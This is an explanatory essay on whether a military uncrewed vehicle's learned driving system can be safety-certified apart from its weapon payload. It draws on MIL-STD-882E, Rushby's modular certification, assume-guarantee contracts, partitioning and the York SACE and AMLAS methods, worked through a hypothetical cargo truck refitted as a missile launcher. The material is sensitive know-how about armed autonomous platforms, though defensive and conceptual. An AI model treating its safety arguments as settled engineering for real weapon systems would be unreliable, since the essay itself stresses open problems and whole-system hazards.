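# Can a military driving or navigation AI be assured separately from the weapon its vehicle carries?

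## What would it mean to assure the driving system separately from the weapon?

An armed uncrewed vehicle is a ground vehicle, aircraft or vessel that carries a weapon but no crew. Its driving system may be separate from the controls that aim and fire the weapon. The driving system, or the navigation system on an aircraft or vessel, is the software and sensors that locate the vehicle, plan its path and move it.

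Separate assurance means showing with evidence that the driving system is safe, then reusing that result whenever the vehicle carries a different weapon or other load. The opposite approach is to examine the whole armed vehicle again for every combination, and many arrangements lie between the two.

### The parts and what passes between them

The platform is the vehicle without its payload, and includes the chassis, engine, brakes and power supply. The driving system controls its movement. The weapon payload consists of the weapon, its mount, its ammunition and its fire control, which is the equipment and software that aim the weapon and permit or prevent firing. An operator link, usually by radio, connects these parts to a person who may be some distance away.

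The link carries commands to the vehicle and status reports back. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists what the operator's display should cover: network connectivity, location, battery or power level, message processing, signs of tampering and the status of the weapon. Designers should also make the vehicle obey only valid commands from its authorised controller, which may be a person or software.

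The exchanges between the driving system and the weapon payload are harder for the operator to see. Fire control may need the vehicle's position and heading to aim. The driving system may need a signal that a launcher is down and locked before the vehicle moves. Weight, recoil and vibration pass through the mount even if no one has designed an interface for them.

Weapons also have states, such as armed, and whether a state is acceptable depends on what the whole vehicle is doing. The Department of Defense counts "weapons armed" as a safe state while a vehicle is engaging a target and an unsafe one during logistics. Its guide to unmanned systems lists five example mishaps: abnormal operation or degraded performance, inadvertent firing, firing on an unintended target, damage to the vehicle from its own weapon, and collision. Collision looks like a matter for the maker of the driving system,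 and inadvertent firing like one for the maker of the weapon. Damage from the vehicle's own weapon isn't a matter for either maker, because it depends on where the mount sits, which way the weapon points and what part of the vehicle is in the way.

### A cargo truck that becomes a launcher

In a hypothetical case, an army buys an uncrewed 4x4 truck to carry supplies between a depot and a forward store. Its safety authority approves the truck for up to two tonnes of cargo, on roads and graded tracks, at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, with a remote operator who can stop it. The truck works well for a year. The army then replaces the cargo bed with a missile launcher that comes from another supplier and has its own fire control, but leaves the driving software unchanged.

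The supplier of the driving system would like the old approval to carry over to the armed truck, but whoever must sign for the truck wants to know which parts are still valid. Real programmes, such as the US Marine Corps' missile-carrying ROGUE-Fires, face a similar question.

### Five terms

American defence programmes take their safety vocabulary from MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to death, injury or damage, and a mishap as the harmful event itself. If the truck keeps moving with ice over its obstacle sensor, that is a hazard, and it becomes a mishap if the truck then hits a sentry. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad the mishap would be and how likely it is. A mishap that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, and its risk never drops below "medium", however unlikely it is, unless the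 engineers remove the hazard. The current text dates from September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, and it applies the same process to autonomy, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, distinguishes assurance from a guarantee. Some of the evidence comes from how the system was built and some from tests of the finished product. The army has assurance that its truck stops for pedestrians if it has records of the truck doing so, knows how the supplier developed the detector, and has looked for cases where the detector fails. Dstl advises that people who find no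 unfavourable evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

A safety case organises evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", in the words of the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The authority reduces it to five questions: what are we looking at, what could go wrong, how bad could it be, what can anyone do about it, and what if it happens anyway? For the truck, the claim might be that cargo runs pose no unacceptable risk to people on foot. The argument might be that the truck detects them in time to stop, and the evidence might include braking tests at full load. Adding a launcher changes the answer to the first question, so someone has to review the answers to the other four.

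Verification means checking a system against its specification. If the specification requires the truck to stop within 20 metres from 40 kilometres an hour with two tonnes aboard, a few runs on a test track will show whether it does. Validation, which Dstl defines as checking against what the user needs, establishes whether 20 metres is short enough for a crowded depot.

Finally, certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. The army's safety authority made such a decision when it signed the truck's approval for cargo. In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, the computer scientist Tim Kelly describes the traditional practice as accepting one safety case for an entire system at one point in time. Separate assurance instead needs an authority willing to accept a safety case in pieces and to let one piece change without reassessing the rest.

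### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A supplier who advertises a "certified" driving system could mean several things, and they differ a great deal in how much they promise.

The supplier may mean only that engineers can gather evidence about driving without the weapon. For example, they can test whether the truck detects a person in tall grass without fitting a missile launcher. The Department of Defense's safety standard already has separate tasks for analysing the hazards of a subsystem and those of the whole system. The claim leaves open how long the evidence remains valid. Dstl warns that tests of an AI algorithm mostly give confidence in one specific combination of algorithm, data and computing hardware, and that a change to any of them means testing again.

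A bolder supplier may mean that the driving system can receive a conditional approval, valid only while its listed assumptions hold, and that the army can reuse this approval with several payloads. The European railway signalling standard that Kelly describes offers a precedent. Under it, the maker of a points machine, which moves the rails at a junction, can write a safety case for the machine as a product. An engineer can build on that case to argue that the machine is safe in a certain type of junction, and the safety case for a particular resignalling scheme can then use both arguments. For the truck, this approach would produce one safety case for the driving system, another for its use on 4x4 trucks with payloads inside stated limits, and a third for this truck with this launcher. The third would still be needed, but reusing the first two would make it shorter. How much shorter depends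 on how well the stated limits capture the ways a payload can affect a vehicle.

In the strongest sense, assuring the driving system separately would mean showing that it is safe whatever the vehicle carries. Kelly considers a similar idea when he discusses firms that sell components, such as operating systems, for safety-critical uses. He argues that such a firm cannot produce a self-contained safety case because it sells only part of some future system, and that buyers should be sceptical of any claim it makes about overall safety. It can instead offer a partial case that sets out its claims, evidence and assumed context for the buyer to use. The Military Aviation Authority adopts Kelly's more general point that any argument for safety must consider the context of use. A payload is part of that context. Stopping and waiting for help is a reasonable response to a fault when a truck is carrying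 water, but it could leave live missiles unattended at the roadside if the truck is carrying those. The Department of Defense lists the loss of an unmanned system's weapons among its safety concerns.

The rest of the text tests three claims: that evidence about the driving system can exist without a weapon, that an approval can carry over from one payload to another, and that it can carry over to all payloads. Proving one of these claims does not prove the next.

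### Why armed forces and suppliers want separation

American law requires defence programmes to build weapon systems from modules with well-defined connections as far as practicable. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a January 2025 review by the US Congress's auditors, gives the reasons. A programme can replace one component with little effect on the others, more suppliers can compete to make it, upgrades arrive sooner, and several programmes can share a common part. Operating and sustaining a weapon system accounts for roughly 70 per cent of its lifetime cost, so the savings could be large. A driving system is an obvious candidate. An army that has bought one would like to reuse it under a cargo bed, a launcher or a radar, and to buy each of those from whichever firm makes it best.

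Frequent software releases add to the pressure to assure the driving system separately. Frank Fratrik's *Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE) for Iterative MIL-STD-882E Autonomous Ground Vehicle Safety Programs* describes defence programmes that must buy faster, integrate existing functions and release new versions more often. Fratrik runs a company that sells safety engineering to such programmes, so he has an interest in the problem. A rule of retesting after every change is hard to follow when releases are frequent. Suppose the army has four payloads for its truck and the supplier issues six software releases a year. If every release needs a full test campaign with every payload, that makes 24 campaigns. If the army can approve each release once, it needs six campaigns plus any checks required on the connections between the driving system and the payloads, so separation saves work only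 if those checks are small.

Kelly adds that dividing a safety case into pieces lets different engineering teams work on it at the same time. A team can also revise its own piece without disrupting the other teams' work, provided the piece still delivers what they rely on.

The evidence for these savings is thin. Of the 20 programmes that GAO reviewed, 14 reported using a modular approach at least partly, but none had formally analysed its costs and benefits. Some officials pointed to the added cost and time of the design work, and programmes that answered a 2023 Defense Department survey reported that modular design was expensive to introduce on existing systems, which would include the converted cargo truck. GAO was also studying how easily a programme can swap a component, not whether a safety approval remains valid afterwards. The difference matters because a launcher can fit the truck's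 bolts and data sockets and still make the truck unsafe.

### Why safety engineers doubt it

The basic objection is that hazards belong to the whole system. Kelly writes that safety is not a "sum of parts" property, and he quotes a 1997 British defence standard: "it is impossible to present safety arguments about software in isolation". The Department of Defense, in its own standard, tells engineers to look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment. Adding a launcher to the truck changes at least four of these five, even if the driving software stays the same.

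Kelly is particularly worried about safety objectives that no team deals with because each assumes another has. This could easily happen with the truck. The launcher's supplier assumes that the truck will stand still while a missile leaves the rail. The driving system's supplier assumes that fire control will block a launch while the truck is moving. Each supplier can write a safety case on its own assumption, and the army can file both, without anyone having shown that the truck and the launcher ever exchange the signal on which both cases depend.

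Faults can also cross from one piece to another. Aircraft makers once gave each computer function its own hardware, and Kelly notes that this physical isolation supported separate safety analysis. When functions instead share memory or a data bus, a failure in one can cause failures in others. If the launcher runs on the truck's battery and sends messages over the truck's network, a fault in the launcher may reach the brakes.

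Ground vehicles pose an added difficulty because people tend to be close by. Fratrik points out that military ground autonomy operates near other vehicles, personnel and structures, and that programmes rely on different safety measures as the technology matures. At first a programme relies on a safety driver in the vehicle, later on an emergency stop and keeping people away, then on detecting obstacles, and then on steering around them. An approval granted at one stage assumes that stage's protections are in place. If the cargo truck was approved partly because soldiers kept well clear of it on the depot road, that approval provides less assurance once a crew has to walk up and reload the launcher.

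None of this rules out division, and Kelly himself favours it, provided that engineers record every dependence between the pieces. The Military Aviation Authority is more reserved and wants a single argument that covers platform, people and environment. Civil aviation uses separate safety arguments from the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline. The authority thinks this works because all commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood context, which military flying lacks. The comparison with a driving system and a weapon is loose, because civil aviation divides its argument by responsibility rather than by component, but the point about context still applies. A cargo truck that runs the same track between a depot and a store every day has something like an airline's stable context, but a launcher that moves to a new firing site each night does not.

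## Under what conditions can two interacting systems be certified apart?

Aircraft engineers faced the question of separate certification around 2000, when they were moving aircraft functions from separate computers onto shared ones. Regulators certified only whole aircraft, so a supplier who sold the same software for a second aircraft could reuse its safety argument only informally. *Modular Certification* (2001), a report John Rushby of SRI International wrote for NASA, sets out what would have to be true before an authority could certify two functions separately and then combine the results. Engineers can check a driving system and a fire-control system against the same conditions.

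### What the Concorde tyre rules out

The most ambitious version of separate certification splits an aircraft into a component, X, and everything else, Y. Separate teams examine X and Y, each in isolation, and an integration argument shows that the two are safe together. The supplier of X could then write its safety argument once and use it for every aircraft that contains X. Rushby notes that this helps only if the integration argument costs less than examining X and Y together and is no less safe.

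Rushby uses the example of Concorde's tyres to argue that separate certification in its most general form is infeasible. The tyres meet the rest of the aircraft at two declared interfaces, one mechanical (between the wheels and the runway) and one thermal (because hot tyres fold into the aircraft after take-off). Engineers can work out from these interfaces how strong the tyres must be, what weight and speed they must bear and how well they must shed water. None of these requirements concerns fuel, yet a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, as engineers had learned from the crash near Paris in July 2000. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on a different aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine it on that aircraft. Designers define interfaces for normal operation, but much of certification concerns malfunctions, which can spread by routes that no interface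 diagram shows. By the same reasoning, the supplier of a driving system can't show from the driving system alone that it is safe with every payload an army might fit.

Software cannot be certified separately from a system if it controls part of that system. Nobody can judge the software for a thrust reverser, which redirects a jet engine's thrust to slow the aircraft on landing, without considering the reverser, or judge a truck's braking software without knowing the truck.

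The version of separate certification that Rushby finds workable concerns two software functions in one known aircraft. One team certifies the first function in that aircraft using assumptions about the second, another team does the reverse, and someone then shows that each function satisfies the assumptions made about it. Driving software and fire-control software fit this pattern, with a truck in place of the aircraft. But replacing a cargo bed with a launcher changes the truck as well as the fire-control software, because the launcher makes the truck heavier and taller, and Rushby's workable version holds the vehicle fixed. An approval that is to survive a change of payload must therefore specify the limits of weight, balance and so on within which the truck still counts as the same truck.

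### Partitioning

According to Rushby's slides from the early 2000s, *Modular Certification Research Activities*, one component can harm another in three ways. It can corrupt or monopolise something they share, such as memory. It can send bad data over a channel they are meant to use. Or it can create a hazard through the physical machine they both control.

When components share resources, partitioning must ensure that a faulty component has no effect on a healthy one beyond what it could cause through their declared interface. The protection has to come from outside the components, because nobody can rely on failed software to stay out of another component's memory. On a shared processor, a small operating system can stop one program from writing into another's memory or taking all the computing time. On a shared network, extra hardware can limit when each computer transmits, so that a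 faulty one can't block the others. Rushby considered the CAN bus, the network found in most road vehicles, unsuitable for highly critical uses.

An army could separate a truck's driving system from its fire control by giving each its own computer and connecting them through a single narrow data link, much as older aircraft did. This would require more hardware but make the separation easier to demonstrate. If the two systems share a computer or a network, the army needs evidence that the partitioning mechanism works, although it can reuse that evidence with each new payload. A shared battery needs similar protection, so that a jammed launcher motor can't lower the voltage at the brake controller.

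Partitioning alone can establish that certain information never flows, for instance that no message from the launcher reaches the brakes. It can't make permitted messages correct, so fire control can still report that the launcher is locked when it is not.

### Promises that depend on each other

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component will do as long as listed conditions about its surroundings hold. It covers both the permitted messages and the behaviour behind them. Contracts between two components can easily become circular, with each guarantee relying on the other, and Rushby warns that such reasoning can be unsound.

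Two suppliers can both keep their contracts and still produce an unsafe truck if each contract assumes what the other guarantees. Suppose the supplier of the driving system promises to keep the truck's movements gentle as long as the launcher stays locked down, because a raised launcher makes the truck sway. The launcher's supplier promises that the launcher will stay locked down as long as the truck's movements are gentle, because a violent jolt could open the latch. If the truck lurches and the latch opens at the same instant, neither supplier has broken its promise, because the condition on each promise has failed.

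Engineers can repair the argument by dividing the mission into short steps. The driving supplier then promises gentle movement at each step if the launcher was locked at every earlier step, and the launcher's supplier promises a locked launcher at each step if movement was gentle at every earlier step. If either promise ever failed, there would be a first step at which that happened. But movement was gentle and the launcher was locked at every step before it, so both suppliers must deliver what they promised at this step too. This is a contradiction, so neither promise ever fails. The new promises are also harder to keep, because the latch has to survive a jolt at the moment it happens, and the truck has to remain steady for at least one step after the latch opens. Rushby relies on a rule for sound circular reasoning that Kenneth McMillan published in 1999, and he checked the rule with a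 program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The step-by-step argument works for promises that something bad will never happen, but promises that something will eventually happen need more care. If the driving system sends "parked" only after it receives "launcher ready", and fire control sends "launcher ready" only after it receives "parked", both can follow their rules forever while nothing happens. Rushby advises that no component should let another control its progress. The driving system should write its position and the time into a buffer and carry on. Fire control should read the buffer, check how old the entry is, and refuse to fire if it is stale. If the driving system had to wait for an acknowledgement, a crash in the fire-control computer could leave the driving software stuck mid-journey, even though such a scheme looks more reliable.

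Rushby (2011) writes in *Composing Safe Systems* that two suppliers working in ignorance of each other would need good luck or "unusual prescience" to choose assumptions and guarantees that fit together. He suggests calculating the weakest assumptions under which a component still works. His example is a pair of identical processors that do the same calculation and shut down if their answers differ. The obvious assumption is that the two never fail by producing the same wrong answer. An automated search for counterexamples exposed three more assumptions. In one failure it found, the wiring feeds different wrong inputs to two healthy processors, which happen to compute the same wrong result. Designers can remove this problem by comparing the inputs as well. A driving supplier could analyse the logic that handles launcher messages in the same way and publish the resulting assumptions. The search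 covers only what is in the engineers' model, so it wouldn't reveal that the launcher blocks a camera.

### What each side must do when the other fails

Computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning to show that programs work correctly. Certification also has to show that a system can't go badly wrong when other things go wrong. Rushby therefore divides each component's assumptions and guarantees into a normal set and one or more abnormal sets. The abnormal assumptions describe how a neighbour may behave after it fails. In the worst case, they allow it to do anything, including things that look malicious.

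He then requires evidence of three properties. Safe function means that the component does its job safely under every listed combination of its own and its neighbours' faults. The driving system has to drive or stop safely whether fire control sends correct data, old data, nonsense or nothing. It may still have to assume that the weapon never fires while the truck is moving, but fire control's own safety case should establish that anyway. True guarantees means that under the same faults the component delivers at least one of its listed guarantees, normal or abnormal, so that its neighbour has something to rely on. Controlled failure means that a fault in one component never leads to a worse one in another.

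Rushby achieves controlled failure by ranking faults and guarantees in levels, with 0 for normal operation. If a component's own faults are no worse than a given level, and its neighbours deliver guarantees at that level or better, the component must also deliver its guarantees at that level or better. For the truck, the levels might look like this.

| Level | Worst fault | Driving system guarantees | Fire control guarantees |
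|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Normal driving, accurate position | Launcher locked while moving, accurate launcher status |
| 1 | A sensor fails | Walking pace, position marked unreliable | No firing, accurate launcher status |
| 2 | A main computer fails | A separate spring-loaded brake holds the truck | A separate switch cuts the firing circuit |

Suppose the driving system loses a position sensor and drops to level 1. Fire control may respond by blocking all firing, but it must keep reporting whether the launcher is locked. If it stopped reporting, the driving system would have to treat the launcher as unlocked and halt the truck, so losing one sensor would strand an armed vehicle. Rushby calls this kind of cascade a domino effect.

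The failed components in the bottom row can still meet their guarantees only if each contains parts that fail independently, such as a brake that a spring applies whenever the computer stops holding it off. The design therefore needs partitioning within components as well as between them.

Levels also keep the analysis manageable. In *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007), Rushby observes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. If the truck has five interacting components, each with three levels of behaviour, there are 243 combinations. If the levels are ranked, engineers can instead show that one condition holds for each component at each level, which makes 15 conditions in all.

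### Coupling through the plant

Control engineers call the physical thing that a controller controls its "plant". Two controllers can exchange perfect data, or no data at all, and still endanger each other through the plant. Rushby's example is a jet engine and its thrust reverser. The engine must deliver no more than idle thrust while the reverser's doors are unlatched, or the doors could blow off. The reverser's controller therefore needs to send the engine's controller a signal requesting idle thrust. An engineer who studied only the messages that the two controllers already exchange would never discover that this one was missing.

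The truck and its launcher raise the same difficulty. Fire control can raise the launcher correctly and the driving system can take a bend at an approved speed, yet the truck rolls over because the raised launcher has shifted its centre of gravity. Someone has to model the chassis, the load and the slope together to discover that the driving system needs the launcher's position as an input. Partitioning doesn't help here because the launcher affects the truck's stability physically.

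Rushby sees no way to avoid a hazard analysis of the whole machine at this point, though he expects some analyses of particular pairs of components to become routine. The results become requirements on each controller. Once the army's engineers have found the rollover hazard, they can add "limit speed in bends unless the launcher is locked" to the driving system's contract, and the driving supplier can verify it without having the launcher. But the army has to analyse the whole vehicle first, and again when a new payload changes the plant.

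### What an untested assumption costs

Ariane 501, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, shows what can happen when a reused component depends on an unrecorded assumption. Its inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and motion, had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had a greater horizontal velocity, which caused an arithmetic overflow in the software. The backup unit had already failed for the same reason. The flight control system then read diagnostic output as flight data and swung the booster nozzles as far as they would go, which destroyed the rocket. Rushby blames a failure to record two assumptions, one about the maximum horizontal velocity and the other that only random hardware faults could make a unit fail, so that two failures together were improbable. He admits that everyone cites Ariane 501 to support their own favourite remedy, but it is still a close parallel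 to a driving system that performs well on a cargo truck and then moves to a launcher truck.

Basic probability shows how heavily such assumptions weigh. Let H be the event that a hazard occurs during one hour of a mission, and let A be the event that every assumption in the driving system's safety case holds throughout that hour. The assumptions either all hold or they don't, so

P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A).

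No probability exceeds 1. Replacing P(A) in the first term and P(H | not A) in the second by 1 can only make the right-hand side larger, which gives

P(H) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A).

The chance of a hazard is at most the chance of a hazard when the assumptions hold plus the chance that they fail.

Suppose tests and analysis show that a hazard occurs once in 100,000 hours when the assumptions hold, and that the assumptions fail once in 1,000 hours. The bound on the hazard rate is then 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101 per hour, or about 1 in 1,000. Making the driving system ten times safer would lower this bound by less than 1 per cent, whereas it would fall to 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000, if the assumptions failed a tenth as often.

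The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every failed assumption causes a hazard. Abnormal guarantees can lower it. If the driving system copes safely with nine out of ten assumption failures, the total again falls to about 1 in 9,000, even though the assumptions fail just as often. An army can therefore reduce the risk either by making an assumption less likely to fail or by making the driving system less reliant on it.

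Safety cases usually list many assumptions, and the chances that each one fails add up. Ten assumptions that each fail once in 10,000 hours can together fail as often as once in 1,000 hours. This upper limit holds even if the failures are related. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the same rule to software agents built on language models. Its three layers of protection share one model, so their failures are related and their probabilities can't be multiplied as if they were independent. A driving system and a launcher that share a battery have a similar problem.

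An army with several payloads can reuse the evidence for one term of the bound, P(H | A), if the listed assumptions cover every way in which a payload affects driving. It has to estimate the other term, P(not A), separately for each payload, because a cargo bed and a launcher violate the assumptions at different rates. Both terms are hard to estimate. Rushby argues that engineers can't measure or predict software failure rates accurately much below 1 in 1,000, so a claim of 1 in 100,000 would rest partly on judgement about how the supplier built the software.

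### Does safety belong only to whole systems?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, takes the whole-system objection further than Kelly does and has long opposed certifying safety by parts. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the central sentence of her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". In the trade magazine *Control*, she adds that accidents increasingly occur even though nothing failed, because of problems in the design and in how components interact. *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from DNV, a Norwegian firm that certifies ships and industrial equipment, takes the same position.

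Rushby accepts that safety is a property of the whole system but denies that engineers must therefore examine everything together. A truck's weight is also a property of the whole truck, yet anyone can find it by adding up the weights of the parts. In his view, the real obstacles are that designers don't control interactions well enough and that methods for combining proofs leave out faults and the physical system being controlled, both of which can be improved.

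The record of aircraft software supports Leveson on an important point. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. A contract is a kind of requirement, so a team can prove that its component satisfies its contract even when the contract omits something important. Rushby concedes that even with a perfect framework for combining components, engineers must still think of all the right properties. In the slides *Beyond Integration*, he also concedes that compositional assurance "may not be fully achievable".

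However, certifying a whole system can also miss dangerous interactions. Rushby cites an incident in which false signals from thrust reversers made an aircraft retract its wing slats, which provide extra lift, during take-off. The authority had certified that aircraft as a whole and could have inspected every interaction. He also notes that manufacturers now buy in so many subsystems that they may no longer understand the whole aircraft. An army that buys a truck, a driving system and a launcher from three firms may have the same problem.

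A small amount of direct evidence comes from cars. In *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, Black and Koopman (2009) divided a semi-autonomous car's safety goals into goals for its main subsystems and monitored both sets while the system ran. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the whole-system goals but missed others, so subsystem evidence alone was not enough. Monitoring at both levels also revealed some safety-related errors that could otherwise have gone unnoticed.

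Civil aviation's 2005 guidance for shared computers essentially requires robust partitioning and a demonstration that each function works alone and then alongside the others on a fully loaded platform. As Rushby described the American rules in 2011, suppliers could carry data about certain reusable software, such as operating systems, from one certification to the next, but the regulator still certified no software in isolation. A similar compromise for the truck would be to keep the driving system's test records, analyse the hazards of each new combination as a whole, and test the driving system and the launcher together before approval.

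Leveson's argument therefore refutes the claim that a driving system can be safe on its own, but evidence about the system can still hold when the payload changes. A stopping distance measured with a payload of a given weight still applies to a launcher of the same weight, provided that the launcher doesn't change the vehicle's balance or brakes. The army has to check again whether that distance is short enough and whether the conditions of the measurement still apply.

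### Contracts for components that learn

Rushby wrote about conventional software, for which engineers can state exactly what a component should do. Modern driving systems use machine learning to interpret camera images, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers have recently tried to give machine-learning components contracts that hold with a stated probability.

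Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and suppliers' guarantees into one argument and records which evidence supports which claim. One of their two case studies is a simplified automatic braking system that measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle one is too, however wrong the camera is. The researchers can prove this part and use all their simulated tests on the remaining conditions. With the same amount of computing, they obtained a stronger guarantee than by testing the whole system at once.

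The paper also points out that after a change, developers need to recheck only the components that changed, which is the saving armies hope for. But the result depends on simulated surroundings and on sensor guarantees that were assumed without testing. Smoke from a launcher could put the laser outside the conditions covered by its maker's guarantee.

Contracts also fail if the two systems assign different meanings to the same message. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about the interfaces between learned perception and the logical rules that act on it. On the truck, the driving system might send "stationary" when the wheels aren't turning, while fire control interprets it as meaning that the truck is braked, level and will stay put. The message arrives intact and both contracts look satisfied even though the truck may be sliding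 on mud.

A learned component may also deserve more trust in some situations than in others. *CUBICS* (2026) gives each component a contract that states how strongly the evidence supports its guarantee in each situation within the operating domain. A driving system could then have a well-supported guarantee for dry roads by day and a weak one for fog. In principle, engineers can use one component's guarantee to support the next component's assumptions. However, *CUBICS* evaluates only individual components and leaves combinations, which are what matter for a driving system and fire control, to future work.

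In work partly sponsored by the US Air Force, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) examine whether assumptions still hold in a new environment (*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*). They first use recorded runs to model how often the vision system makes errors of each size, with a margin of uncertainty around each figure. They then calculate the highest chance of unsafe behaviour that the model allows. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the system's behaviour there still falls within the model. The result is a nested statement, such as a 95 per cent chance that the vehicle is safe on at least 99 per cent of runs. The remaining 5 per cent serves as P(not A) in the bound, although it expresses a degree of belief rather than a count of failures per hour.

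In tests on two simple tasks, following waypoints and driving a simulated car up a hill, the method reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones. But it assumes the vehicle's dynamics are known and looks for changes in the images the vision system receives. A launcher can alter both the dynamics and the images, so an army would have to supply a new model of how the truck moves before it could use the method to check the cameras.

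## What can be shown about a learned driving system before any weapon is fitted?

Someone has to produce evidence that a driving system meets its contract, even though nobody can fully specify its learned parts. The University of York has published two linked methods for building a safety case in this situation. SACE covers the whole autonomous vehicle, and AMLAS covers its machine-learning components. An army could apply both to a cargo truck before anyone proposes fitting a launcher to it.

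### From operating domain to safety requirements

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages. In the first, engineers define the operating domain and the tasks that the vehicle will perform in it without human help. They have to judge how much detail to include. Listing "doors" in an office robot's domain is too vague if some doors are translucent, because a laser scanner may not detect those. For a truck, "vegetation" would not separate tall grass, which the truck can drive through, from saplings, which it can't. But detail soon becomes unmanageable, because ten features with four values each give more than a million combinations.

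The engineers also describe scenarios within the domain, such as the truck meeting a foot patrol at a blind bend. Nobody can list every scenario in an open environment, and the engineers will not have designed protection for those they miss. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest checking the list against records from vehicles in service.

In the second stage, engineers look for hazards in the vehicle's decisions. Suppose a soldier is standing on the track. The truck can carry on, slow down, steer around him or stop, and the engineers work out the result of each choice, both when the software has detected him and when it hasn't. They do the same for an empty track where the software wrongly detects a soldier, because an unexpected stop could cause the next truck in a convoy to run into the first. They describe each hazard without saying what the software detected, because the same hazard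 can have different causes, such as the software missing the soldier or detecting him correctly and still driving on.

The engineers use these hazards to derive requirements for the whole vehicle. For example, the truck might have to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The necessary distance depends on assumptions about both vehicles' brakes and the friction of the surface, which the engineers have to record and justify in the safety case. Over the next three stages, they pass the requirements down to subsystems, justify the design and look for dangerous failures that the design introduces.

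The seventh stage concerns a vehicle that leaves its operating domain. The truck may fail to detect that it has crossed the boundary, report a crossing that never happened, or keep reporting that it is outside after conditions have returned to normal. It also needs a plan for limiting the risk while it is outside. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a truck can't end the storm that put it outside its own. Handing control to a person takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering, and at 40 kilometres an hour the truck would cover almost 390 metres in that time. The usual alternative is to stop, although that may not be safe once the truck carries a weapon.

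The last stage is verification. Tests on the real truck are the most directly relevant evidence but cover few situations. Simulation can cover rare and dangerous situations, provided someone shows that it resembles reality. Mathematical proof covers every case within a model of the truck, so its value depends on how well the model matches the truck. Hawkins and colleagues advise using proof only together with testing.

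SACE stops when the vehicle enters service, and it relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". An army that applies it still has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Assuring the learned parts

AMLAS starts from the requirements that a vehicle-level process such as SACE assigns to a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues later described it in a journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). Its six stages cover the component's role, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The process is laborious, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports 34 separate items of evidence.

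Paterson and colleagues give the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. They start with how many missed signs would be tolerable in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how many signs a car meets over that distance. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the braking distance and how many detections the planning software needs. From these, they derive a requirement that the system detect a sign in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in less than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

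The developers cannot train a model directly on requirements in this form, so they translate the requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. The model must reach that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the signs.

Data then takes over much of the role of a specification, so the team has to show that it is relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between the kinds of object, and complete enough to cover the listed conditions. In the example, the team collected its images in Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so it has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It also has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. An army that trained its truck on pictures of a depot in summer would have the same two problems.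 If it added synthetic images of snow, it would also have to check whether the model responds to them as it does to images of real snow.

Developers must not choose the data for the final test. Other people collect it and deliberately include hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. For some networks, a tool can also prove that fog below a certain level won't change how the network classifies a given image. Such a proof covers only the images examined and a mathematical model of fog, and current methods can't handle many of the large networks used in industry.

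Installing the model on the vehicle can invalidate some of this work. Small onboard computers often need a compressed version that stores the network's numbers less precisely, so Paterson and colleagues require the team to repeat the verification on the hardware that will run it.

The evidence that AMLAS improves safety is still limited. Its developers wrote most of what is available, and they say they are still evaluating the process. They list setting precise safety scores for a model and justifying the choice of data as unsolved problems. They also report a hazard that the process missed and nobody had foreseen. After a hospital system for diagnosing prostate cancer entered clinical use, staff found that it had correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

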